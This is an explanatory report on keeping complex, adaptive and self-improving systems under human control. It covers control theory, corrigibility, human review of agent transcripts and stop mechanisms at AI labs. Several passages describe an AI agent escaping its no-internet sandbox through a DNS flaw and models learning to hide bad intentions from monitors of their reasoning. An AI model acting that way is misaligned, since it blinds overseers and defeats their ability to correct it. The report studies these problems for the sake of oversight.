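# Keeping Complex, Adaptive and Self-Improving Systems Under Human Control: An Under-Studied Research Problem

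## The problem, where it came from and the terms it needs

Control engineering, safety engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) research share the problem of keeping complex, adaptive and self-improving systems under human control. Human control means the ability of authorised people to understand, direct, correct and stop a system in time for it to matter. Safety engineering identifies how a technical system could cause harm and shows that the risk is acceptably small. Most of its methods assume that the machine engineers assess is the same machine that will run. A team studies, tests and approves a design, and the approval holds until the design changes. Software checking makes a similar assumption. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that programmers define the correctness of traditional software relative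 to a fixed and known model of the machine. The assumption is less reliable when a system's behaviour depends on how hundreds of parts interact, or when the system adjusts itself while running. It is least reliable for a system that can rewrite the procedure by which it improves.

### The feedback loop

The basic idea of control engineering is feedback, which means measuring what a system is doing, comparing the measurement with what is wanted, and acting on the difference. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a standard textbook chapter, opens with the example of a household thermostat. The house is the controlled system, and a sensor measures the temperature of one room. A controller compares the reading with a target, or "setpoint", that somebody in the house has chosen, and controls the furnace accordingly.

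Suppose it is 50°F outside and a thermostat's target rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The reading is now below the target, so the controller opens the gas valve. The furnace heats the house faster than the walls lose heat, and the room warms until it is slightly above 65°F. The controller then shuts the furnace off, the room cools to slightly below the target, and the controller turns the furnace back on. Engineers call the rule that turns readings into actions the control law (University of Illinois, *ECE 486 Control Systems* lecture notes). In an ordinary thermostat, the control law never changes.

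A car's cruise control shows how much feedback buys. In the Pearson chapter's simplified model, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph. Write *u* for the throttle angle, *w* for the grade in percent, *r* for the target speed and *y* for the actual speed, so that *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. A controller that ignores the speedometer and simply sets *u* = *r*/10 gives *y* = *r* − 5*w*, and the car loses 5 mph on the hill. A controller that uses the speedometer and sets *u* = 10(*r* − *y*) gives

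*y* = (100/101)*r* − (5/101)*w*

and the same hill now costs about a twentieth of a mile per hour. There is a small price, since the car runs at roughly 64.4 mph on level ground when the driver asked for 65. But nobody had to tell the controller about the hill. This is why a fixed controller can cope with a good deal of change in the world around it, and why "fixed" is not an insult in this field.

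Feedback can also cause problems. If the controller reacts too strongly, the loop can become unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. Feedback also makes the motion of each part depend on the others, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the summary page of another control textbook, lists as a drawback. Engineers faced these problems long before they had a theory of them. James Watt patented his governor for steam engines in 1788, but James Clerk Maxwell didn't publish the first theoretical study of governors until 1868, when England already had more than 75,000 of them, according to the University of Illinois notes.

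In every system discussed below, the controller, human or not, controls a measurement, which may differ from the thing people care about. A thermostat near a lit fireplace will hold the living room at 68°F while someone in the study shivers, even though the loop is working perfectly. The textbook describes a house where new ovens were put against the wall behind the thermostat, and the study now gets cold whenever dinner is baking. It also tells of a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a reading below 300 degrees, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control, but the story also shows that a human controller can keep the measurement on target without controlling what it is supposed to measure.

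The people in the house form a second loop around the first, and human control of a machine means this outer loop. They notice that they are cold, work out why, and then change the target, move the thermostat or switch the furnace off.

### Four thermostats

An ordinary thermostat is a fixed system. An inspector who knows the control law, the furnace and the house can predict what the thermostat will do on any cold night, and last winter's test results still apply this winter, apart from the effects of wear.

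Prediction gets harder when the same device is in an office building. Staff at the University of California, Davis, investigated complaints of cold in Tupper Hall and found that one hallway thermostat controlled the heating and cooling of seven offices, according to the university's *An Unideal Spot For a Thermostat*. The system worked hard to cool the hallway, and the cold air went into the offices. The usual remedy is to give each space its own control loop. *Thermal Zoning For HVAC Design* explains that large buildings often need separate loops because in spring and autumn one side may need heat while the other needs cooling. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) But heat still leaks between neighbouring zones. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), from researchers at Purdue University, criticises field trials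 that put a few zones of a large building under an advanced controller and report the energy saved in those zones alone. Part of the apparent saving may be heat supplied by equipment in neighbouring zones.

The interactions can extend beyond a single building. Engineers at Cornell University studied data volunteered by owners of Ecobee smart thermostats and found higher peaks in heating demand in homes with the devices, Utility Dive reported. Many households let the temperature fall overnight, and the thermostats' default setting turns the heat back on before dawn, so they all start up together, according to Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022). Few homes had electric heat pumps yet, so this was mostly a future risk. Still, each thermostat was doing its job and saving its owner money, and inspecting any one of them would not have revealed the spike.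 In a complex system like this, the overall behaviour depends on interactions among many parts, and nobody can work it out by examining the parts one by one.

An adaptive system changes its own settings in operation, by a rule that itself stays fixed. Some home thermostats, for example, have a motion detector. They record when people are at home and use the pattern to work out what the temperature should be through the day. Control engineers mostly use the word for something slightly different, the automatic adjustment of a controller's parameters in real time, which is how Landau, Lozano and colleagues describe it in their textbook. An adaptive thermostat of that sort would leave the target temperature unchanged and alter how hard it drives the furnace as it gathered evidence about the house. *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes the general structure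 as two loops, the regular feedback loop and another that adjusts the controller's parameters.

Both kinds fit the definition, but they affect human control differently. A thermostat that retunes its response still works toward the temperature its owner chose. One that learns the target makes part of that choice itself, and an owner who disagrees has to notice before they can correct it. In either case, an inspector's record of the settings goes out of date within days, but the rule for changing them stays the same, so the inspector can examine which settings that rule could ever produce.

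The self-improving thermostat is a hypothetical example. Its maker supplies a program that drafts changes to the thermostat's software. This program is the updater, the procedure that proposes changes to a system. A second program tests each draft on last winter's weather and keeps those that burn less gas while holding the hallway at its target temperature. This is the evaluator, the test or judge that decides which proposed changes to keep. The resulting version is a successor, a later version of a system, or a new system built by it, that inherits some of its properties. A system is self-improving if it makes lasting changes to itself or its successor to perform better.

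The badly placed sensor now causes a worse problem. A draft that lets the bedrooms go cold will burn less gas and pass the hallway test, so the evaluator will keep it, and the next round of drafting will start from there. If the drafts may also alter the updater or the evaluator, the system is capable of recursive self-improvement, which is self-improvement that also changes the procedure for making later improvements. Both the settings and the rule for changing them may then differ from what the inspector saw. The inspector can rely only on having checked the parts that the process cannot change, if there are any.

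Whether a system is adaptive or self-improving depends on what one counts as part of its fixed rule. A thermostat that switches among a thousand control laws its maker wrote in advance is adaptive, however erratic the switching looks.

None of the three properties implies another. A building with forty ordinary thermostats is complex but never changes. A learning thermostat in a one-room cabin is adaptive but simple. A self-improving thermostat might install one successor each summer and run it unaltered all winter, so that it stays fixed most of the time. Prediction becomes very difficult when the properties combine. If every house on a street had a learning thermostat, and the price of power rose and fell with the street's demand, each device would be adapting to households that were reacting to the other devices. If one updater served all of them, it could install a bad successor in every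 house overnight.

### From Wiener to the 2015 priorities

Worry about machines escaping human control is much older than computers. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control", a line that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The control engineering version of this worry comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the view that people can always step in and interfere with a machine they have made. He allowed that people can perhaps in principle understand any machine they build, but the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, and then "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".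 His example was a driver who sees a wall but hits it before his reaction can take effect.

Wiener argued that people need feedback from a machine to prevent a disaster. Some human action might change the machine's course, but people may lack the information that would tell them to take it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles can be sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people with an off switch won't know when to press it unless they learn in time what the machine is doing. Wiener added that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

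Wiener's evidence came from programs that play checkers. The simplest game-playing programs rated each move with a fixed formula. A newer kind periodically reviewed the record of past games and reset the formula's weights to those that would have best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, and Wiener concluded that these machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. By the definitions above, the program was merely adaptive, because its list of factors stayed fixed and only the weights changed. So people can lose control of a system, in a limited sense, even if it isn't self-improving. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves but could still turn the program off, and the result of the game had no serious consequences. Wiener ranked machines by level, from those with a rigid policy to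 those whose policy improves with learning, and saw no particular limit to the levels engineers could reach.

Wiener did not leave a method. The blogger aelkus makes this complaint in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, and also objects that Wiener's fables take the designer's side, as if only the designer's wishes were at stake. The second complaint is fair, and it also applies to the word "authorised" in the definition of human control. Who should hold the authority is a political question, but it matters little if nobody can correct the system.

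Five years after Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good extended the discussion from machines that learn to machines that improve themselves. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

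Good's condition is easy to overlook, and organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the passage just before it. But it creates the difficulty, because it makes the machine the source of the instructions for controlling it. Good framed it that way because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", as he wrote in the abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. If people cannot guess the principles, they are poorly placed to work out the controls. Good nevertheless held that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought, wrongly, that someone would more likely than not do so before the year 2000. Burden et al. rightly class nearly all such thinking before the turn of the millennium as extremely speculative, since Good had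 no system on which to test his argument.

Half a century later, the subject appeared on a research agenda. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) grew out of a conference held that year, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, Daniel Dewey, a researcher on machine superintelligence, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, drafted it with input from the attendees. One version is dated 23 January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published the article later that year. An open letter supporting the priorities collected more than 8,000 signatures. Among the long-term topics, Russell and colleagues listed how to verify systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves", perhaps repeatedly, and cited Good. They gave control its own heading, with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

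"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares this research to home insurance, arguing that a modest outlay makes sense if the chance of very capable AI is more than negligible. The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The paper quotes a 2008–09 expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members were mostly sceptical of one but still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computational systems. The argument holds up well now that AI companies hand much of their own coding to the models they build.

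Three questions remain. Why do complexity, adaptation and self-improvement make human control hard? How much of what is needed does existing engineering already provide? Has there been little research on the rest, and if so, why?

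## What human control of a changing system requires

People use "control" for at least four different things, and a system can have one without the others. In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can steer it to any chosen state. Human control, in the sense used so far, depends on what authorised people can do in time. Meaningful human control adds the moral requirement that the system respond to human reasons and that somebody be answerable for what it does. A corrigible system cooperates with people who are correcting it.

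### Four notions of control

Controllability is a mathematical property. Take a house with two rooms, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be how much warmer each room is than the air outside. Each room loses heat to the outside at a rate *k*, and heat leaks between the rooms at a rate *c*. If the first room has a heater with output *u* and the second has none, the temperatures change at these rates:

*x*₁′ = −*kx*₁ + *c*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *u*

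*x*₂′ = −*kx*₂ + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

This house is controllable as long as *c* is not zero, because the heater also warms the second room through the wall. Now suppose a central heater sends the same output *u* to both rooms. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)′ = −(*k* + 2*c*)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

and *u* has dropped out. Any difference between the rooms fades at a rate the heater can't affect, so nobody can use it to make one room warmer than the other.

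The definition is permissive in some ways. It lets *u* be as large as necessary, or negative, as if the heater could also cool. The rooms only have to be at the chosen temperatures for an instant. It also doesn't matter who or what sets *u*. If the heater's dial is in a locked cupboard and the owner has lost the key, the first house is still controllable, though not by the owner. Similarly, some turn of the wheel would have kept Wiener's driver from hitting the wall, but he could not make it in time.

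The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn these into engineering requirements. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must properly understand it, technically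 and morally.

A landlord who fully understands a building's heating and switches it off in January to drive out a tenant has human control of it, but the tracking condition fails because the heating no longer responds to the tenant's need for warmth. A car's airbag is the reverse case. It inflates for a reason everyone in the car would accept, and its engineers understand it and answer for it, but nobody can stop it in the few hundredths of a second it takes to inflate.

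Corrigibility concerns the system's own behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from enforced intervention, in which something outside an AI model decides whether the model may act. The paper also separates two kinds of cooperation. The first concerns whether learning gives a system a reason to avoid interruption, and the second concerns whether the system accepts a new goal when people change the old one. People can control a furnace with a shut-off valve on its gas pipe, but the furnace isn't corrigible, since it neither cooperates nor resists. A model that would stop when asked is corrigible, but people don't control it if nobody is watching to see when it should be stopped.

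These distinctions matter more when the system changes. Engineers work out controllability for particular values of the parameters *k* and *c*, and someone who understands one version of a system may not understand the next. A successor may not accept correction even if its predecessor did. An outside permission check doesn't depend on the system accepting correction, but Pu and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against a descendant running outside it.

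### Four conditions for human control

To control a system, people need enough information about what it is doing, enough time to act, a working means of intervention, and the practical freedom to use it. Liu and Xu cite a definition that covers the first two, requiring that people be able to make informed choices within an adequate time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) address the other two when they discuss off switches in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that a shutdown works if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. They accept that this is often possible, for example with a model running on known machines.

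A lot of information may not be enough for human control. Pu and colleagues describe AI research agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. These agents run an experiment, score it and write the report, so a reviewer may have hundreds of pages to read, all produced by the agent under review. If developers train a model by penalising it whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may stop expressing those intentions but continue the unwanted actions. Reviewers therefore need some evidence that the agent doesn't control.

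In one example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the driver of an automated car has too little time to take over. The car can complete a whole trip by itself, and the manufacturer advertises this. The driver must still stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds, but the car never checks whether the driver is paying attention. The driver has a steering wheel and the authority to use it, but after an hour with nothing to do may need several seconds to understand the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, blaming this driver alone for a crash would be unfair.

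An intervention can work as designed and still fail to stop or correct what it was meant to. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue on other machines or in other organisations. In a self-improving system, the process may also continue in a successor. For example, an agent might save a faulty procedure in its memory, and its developers might later train a new model on that memory. Deleting the memory file would then not change the new model. Pu and colleagues say that a correction has to reach the memories, the model's weights (its internal numbers) and any tasks the system has delegated, and that people should then test whether the behaviour has changed.

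Practical freedom is the easiest condition to overlook. Consider a hospital that relies on an AI service to schedule surgery and check drug doses. The service's operator sees signs of a fault and has an hour to act, a working off switch and the legal authority to use it. But switching off the service would delay surgery and leave nurses checking doses by a method they haven't practised for years, so the operator waits for more evidence.

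The operator may be right to wait. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it would do if the service kept running, and *S* the harm from switching it off. If switching off prevents all of *H*, it is the better choice when *pH* > *S*, or

*p* > *S*/*H*

If *S* is a fifth of *H*, the operator should wait until the fault is at least 20% likely. If the hospital keeps a rehearsed manual system that cuts *S* to a fiftieth of *H*, the operator can act once the fault is 2% likely. The manual system lets the operator use the same switch on much weaker evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend preparing in this way, with independent fallbacks, tested changeover procedures, and staff who still know how to do the work.

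### How much people can review

AI companies now run so many agents that people can look at very little of what they do. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected figures on this in November 2026. Its paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of agents' work as potentially harmful. That is roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

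If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are one or two in every thousand, the weekly total is between 50 million and 100 million. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts, and only one in 2,000 of the flagged ones. Pistillo and colleagues infer that at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

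These ratios cover only the formal review of what monitors find. Employees also see the results of work they give to agents, so people see more than a millionth of the agents' work, though they may not look closely. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Hiring more people would help only up to a point. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading all of them would need 200,000 to 400,000 full-time staff. Reading just the flagged ones would need about 400, which is expensive but possible.

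A small sample can still be useful, depending on how the reviewers choose it. If they picked 50 transcripts at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts were bad. After a year of clean samples, the limit would fall to about 0.12%, which still allows more than 50,000 bad transcripts every week. The yearly figure holds only if the agents' behaviour stayed the same. If the company installed a new model every three months, the reviewers would have to start counting again each time.

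Anthropic selects its 50 transcripts from the flagged ones, using automated filters and AI-written summaries. If the filters work well, people see the worst cases of the week, and one discovery can lead to a correction that affects millions of later sessions. The method is much better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones. Even if people chose at random among the flagged transcripts, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appeared in 6,000 of them, but only a one in 2,000 chance of seeing a fault that appeared once. Good filters would improve both odds, but people can't tell how much the filters miss unless they also read some transcripts that the monitors didn't flag.

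Reviewers can also set a rule for which cases reach them. In selective escalation, an automated judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Its designers first compare its decisions with human ones on test cases, then set the confidence threshold so that the two rarely disagree. Pu and colleagues point out that this limits disagreement with people, who may be wrong. The limit also holds only under certain assumptions about the test cases, so the designers need to recheck it when the evidence available to the judge changes.

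There is currently pressure to reduce human review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Every extra check adds to the wait, so a manager who is free to require one may still be reluctant to do so.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has concentrated on ways to intervene. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes its safeguards from training to public release. They include a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

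*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how the system, called Control Room, works. A research job has to keep requesting more model output from OpenAI's servers. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The servers check the job's permission at its next request and refuse to continue. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it governs. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs.

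This meets the requirement for a working way to intervene in the jobs it covers, which include all of OpenAI's research with its most advanced models. The company's public services have separate arrangements. Halting a job can't undo what a model has already done or stop a program that an agent has started on someone else's computer.

It meets the time condition only in part. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", and the decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, during a training task, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the setup of DNS, the service that turns internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A switch that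 works in 35 seconds would have done little to shorten most of that delay.

A deadline for the decision would have helped more. According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced in August that staff must pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule had applied to the September job, the job would have stopped in under an hour. The rule lets people act on an incident before they understand it. Wiener worried that understanding would come too late, and stopping by default is one of the few practical answers to that problem.

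Control Room depends on monitors for its information, and it cannot give anyone the freedom to act on what they find. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop, however. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Stopping one kind of work may also be less disruptive than it seems. In August OpenAI moved a model called Astra into more secure conditions, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This suggests that a company can tolerate restricting one model while it has other uses for the machines, but halting everything would be a harder test of its willingness to stop.

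Refusing all requests after a breakdown is a sensible default for research, where it usually just delays the work. With the same default in the hospital, a fault in the stopping system would suddenly cut off the scheduling and dose checks.

### Can more monitoring mean less control?

Every safeguard is another part of the system, so it can fail, and it can interact with the other parts in ways nobody planned. By one argument, adding monitoring to a complex system can therefore make it harder to control.

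The review figures give some support to this argument. Suppose a company adds a second monitor, which raises 100,000 false alarms a week on top of the 100,000 flags from the first. If people still read 50 transcripts and have no way to tell which flags are false alarms, they now read one flag in 4,000 instead of one in 2,000. The company could add a third AI system to sort the flags, but then someone has to check the sorting. Monitoring also uses computing power, which gives managers a reason to cut it back. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. And when developers train a model against a monitor, they can teach it to hide the evidence.

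The argument is much weaker against safeguards that produce nothing for people to interpret. A spending limit or a missing network connection works without anyone having to judge what an agent intends. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards prevent a dangerous action without detecting anything. Tested shutdown procedures help in a similar way, because staff who have rehearsed them have fewer decisions to make during an emergency. Safety engineers use the same idea in runtime assurance, where a simple, trusted component takes over before a complex one crosses a safety limit.

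But simple limits can have holes. In September, the agent was able to break a simple rule against internet access because one service was badly configured. A monitor found the hole, and OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers. Monitoring improved control here mainly because it led to a repair that didn't depend on more monitoring.

A stopping procedure that worked on one version may fail on the next, particularly if the system can change how it makes updates. Pu and colleagues recommend testing again after such a change to see whether people can still stop the system and whether their corrections last. The studies they reviewed focused more on whether such systems became more capable than on whether people could still intervene effectively.

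## Complexity: control of systems with many interacting parts

A jet engine has thousands of parts, often more than a small financial market has traders, but the engine is much easier to predict. Its designers chose how each part would act on the others, while traders change their behavior according to what they expect other traders to do. Writers on the subject usually call the engine complicated and the market complex.

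Suppose many investors have told their brokers to sell when the price falls, and each 1% fall sets off sales that push the price down by a further *g* percent. If bad news knocks 1% off the price, the total fall in percent is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is less than 1. If *g* is 0.45, the price falls by about 1.8%. If twice as many investors adopt the rule and *g* rises to 0.9, the same news causes a 10% fall. At *g* = 1 the falls stop shrinking, and the price drops until something outside the model intervenes. Nobody's instructions differ between the mild case and the crash, so reading one investor's instructions would not reveal which was coming.

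The example contains interaction, because each sale affects other investors, and feedback, because falling prices cause sales that lower prices further. The crash is an example of emergence, which means that a whole behaves in ways that we can't see by examining its parts one at a time. This crash isn't mysterious, since we can predict it with a line of algebra. Size alone doesn't produce emergence. For example, we can calculate the weight of a million bricks by multiplying the weight of one by a million.

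The line between complicated and complex systems is blurred, because a complicated machine can also behave in ways that none of its parts can on their own. For example, the airflow through a jet engine's compressor can break down and reverse, which engineers call a surge. Engineers can provoke a surge on a test stand and design the engine's controls to avoid it, because the next engine of that model will surge under much the same conditions. Market crashes are harder to study this way because traders remember the last crash and may trade differently as a result.

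In this report, a complex system is one with many interacting parts, and whether such systems are hard to control is an open question. Some people use "complex" to mean hard to understand, which makes the answer yes almost by definition. The gas in a boiler consists of trillions of trillions of colliding molecules, yet one valve can control its pressure, because the operator doesn't need to control where any particular molecule goes.

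### How many responses a controller needs

The best-known general limit on control comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents it as a game played on a grid, where each row is a possible disturbance and each column is a possible response. When a disturbance occurs, the regulator observes it and selects a response, and the cell where that row and column meet gives the outcome.

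Take a table with 64 disturbances and 8 responses. Ashby's law needs the assumption that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would end differently. Any one outcome then appears at most 8 times in the whole table, once per column, and can take care of at most 8 disturbances. Handling all 64 therefore leaves at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. With the number of possibilities, or "variety", measured in logarithms, the general rule is

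*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

which in this case is 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Eight is the minimum, and an unlucky table could force more. The regulator also has to know which disturbance it faces. A supervisor who receives only 8 distinguishable kinds of report can't make use of more than 8 responses, even with 64 available.

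Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, dismissed the law as "a limited tautology" that could lead designers to miss other options. Ashby had partly conceded the point, writing that the law concerns possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. The law is certainly true when its assumption holds, but the assumption often fails in practice. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to 64/(8*k*), and at *k* = 8 a single outcome is possible. Ashby's example of such buffering is a tortoise's shell, which makes many different bites and blows equally harmless. He contrasted the tortoise with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to answer each thrust with the right parry.

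An off switch works like the shell. If switching a system off always leads to the same safe state, the "off" column contains one outcome repeated 64 times, and one response is enough. People may therefore be able to stop a system that is far too complex for them to steer. This fails for the hospital's AI service described earlier, because the result of switching it off depends on which operations are under way.

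### How many parts people have to drive

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses people have, but control also depends on where in the system they can apply them. In the two-room house of the previous section, the central heater couldn't make one room warmer than the other because both rooms received the same signal. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) shows how to count the parts of a network that need separate signals.

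They represent a system as nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow from node 1 to node 2 means that node 1 affects node 2. The states of the nodes, *x*, follow the linear equation d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *A* holds the strengths of the arrows and *B* shows which nodes receive the outside inputs *u*. They look for the smallest number of "driver nodes", nodes that need their own input, from which a controller could steer the whole network to any state.

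The number of driver nodes depends on the maximum matching, the largest set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Every node without a matched arrow pointing at it needs its own input, so a network with *N* nodes and *M* matched arrows needs *N* − *M* driver nodes, or one if *N* = *M*.

In a directed chain, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, all three arrows have different starts and ends, so they all belong to the matching. Only node 1 has no arrow pointing at it, and driving it is enough. In a star, where node 1 points to nodes 2, 3 and 4, all three arrows start at the same node, so the matching can contain only one of them. That leaves 4 − 1 = 3 driver nodes, the hub and two of the others. Driving the hub alone is not enough because if *x*₂′ = *ax*₁ and *x*₃′ = *bx*₁, then *bx*₂ − *ax*₃ never changes, whatever anyone does to the hub.

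The method needs only the pattern of arrows, because the result holds for nearly all possible strengths of those arrows. Liu and colleagues applied it to dozens of real networks and calculated that a controller would have to drive about 80% of the nodes in networks of genes that regulate one another, and about a third of the nodes in the Texas power grid. Sparse networks with very uneven connections needed the most driver nodes, and these tended not to be the best-connected nodes. But they also calculated that one driver node would be enough for a network of 77 nodes inside a manufacturing company, and it is hard to believe that one employee could steer all the others into any combination of states.

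Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, objected to how the model treats a node left alone. In most of the networks, the node keeps its state forever, whereas real animals die, molecules break down and rooms cool. If each node's state fades at its own rate, a single input can control almost any network, as long as it reaches every node directly or through others. In the star, the same signal from the hub would then leave a different trace in each outer node. They also thought it unreasonable to conclude that a single input is enough for real networks, and took this as a reason to distrust the whole approach.

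In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) replied that the single-input result assumes the nodes fade at unrelated rates. If every node fades at the same rate, the original count is still correct. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) surveys a stricter test, in which control must work for every possible set of non-zero strengths and every fading rate. Under that test the chain still needs one driver and the star three, so someone who doesn't know the star's fading rates should plan for three drivers.

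The more practical objection is that a system can be controllable in theory but take too much effort to control. Cowan and colleagues argue that engineers should ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable. Suppose one room of the house loses heat 1% faster than the other. In theory, the central heater can now bring the rooms to any two temperatures for an instant. But to keep them one degree apart by steady heating, it would have to keep the house at least 100 degrees warmer than the air outside.

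Liu and Barabási measure effort by adding up the square of the input over time. For the most expensive change of state in a network of *N* nodes, the effort grows roughly as *e*^*N* with one driver and as *e*^(*N*/*N*_D) with *N*_D drivers. Leaving out constants, a network of 100 nodes gives about 10⁴³ with one driver and about 22,000 with ten. Computing the control signal can also fail. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) reports that, for random networks, numerical attempts always failed when the number of drivers was below a sharp threshold. To hold a system in place, people also need at least as many separate inputs as quantities they want to keep at chosen values, as Cowan and colleagues point out.

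All of this assumes linear equations, and real networks are rarely linear. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, modelled collapsed networks of plants and pollinators. They held one pollinator species at a healthy level and measured how readily the rest recovered as conditions improved. The best-connected species were usually the most useful, but the linear method tended to rank poorly connected ones higher. The two rankings agreed well in only one of 43 networks. In a gene network, some of the genes that the linear method selected most often could not restore the system. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, found that methods based on the arrows alone sometimes identify too many critical variables and sometimes too few.

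So people can't tell from a map of a system's connections how many parts they need to control. But the pollinator results are also encouraging, because managing one species was sometimes enough to get a collapsed system working again. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) adds that large nonlinear networks can be manageable when control can work locally. People who only want to return a system to a safe condition may need to control far fewer parts than people who want to steer it into any state they choose.

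### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The mathematics above also assumes that the controller knows what state the system is in. In 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not know what state their reactor was in. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received a signal to close. Another instrument indicated that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

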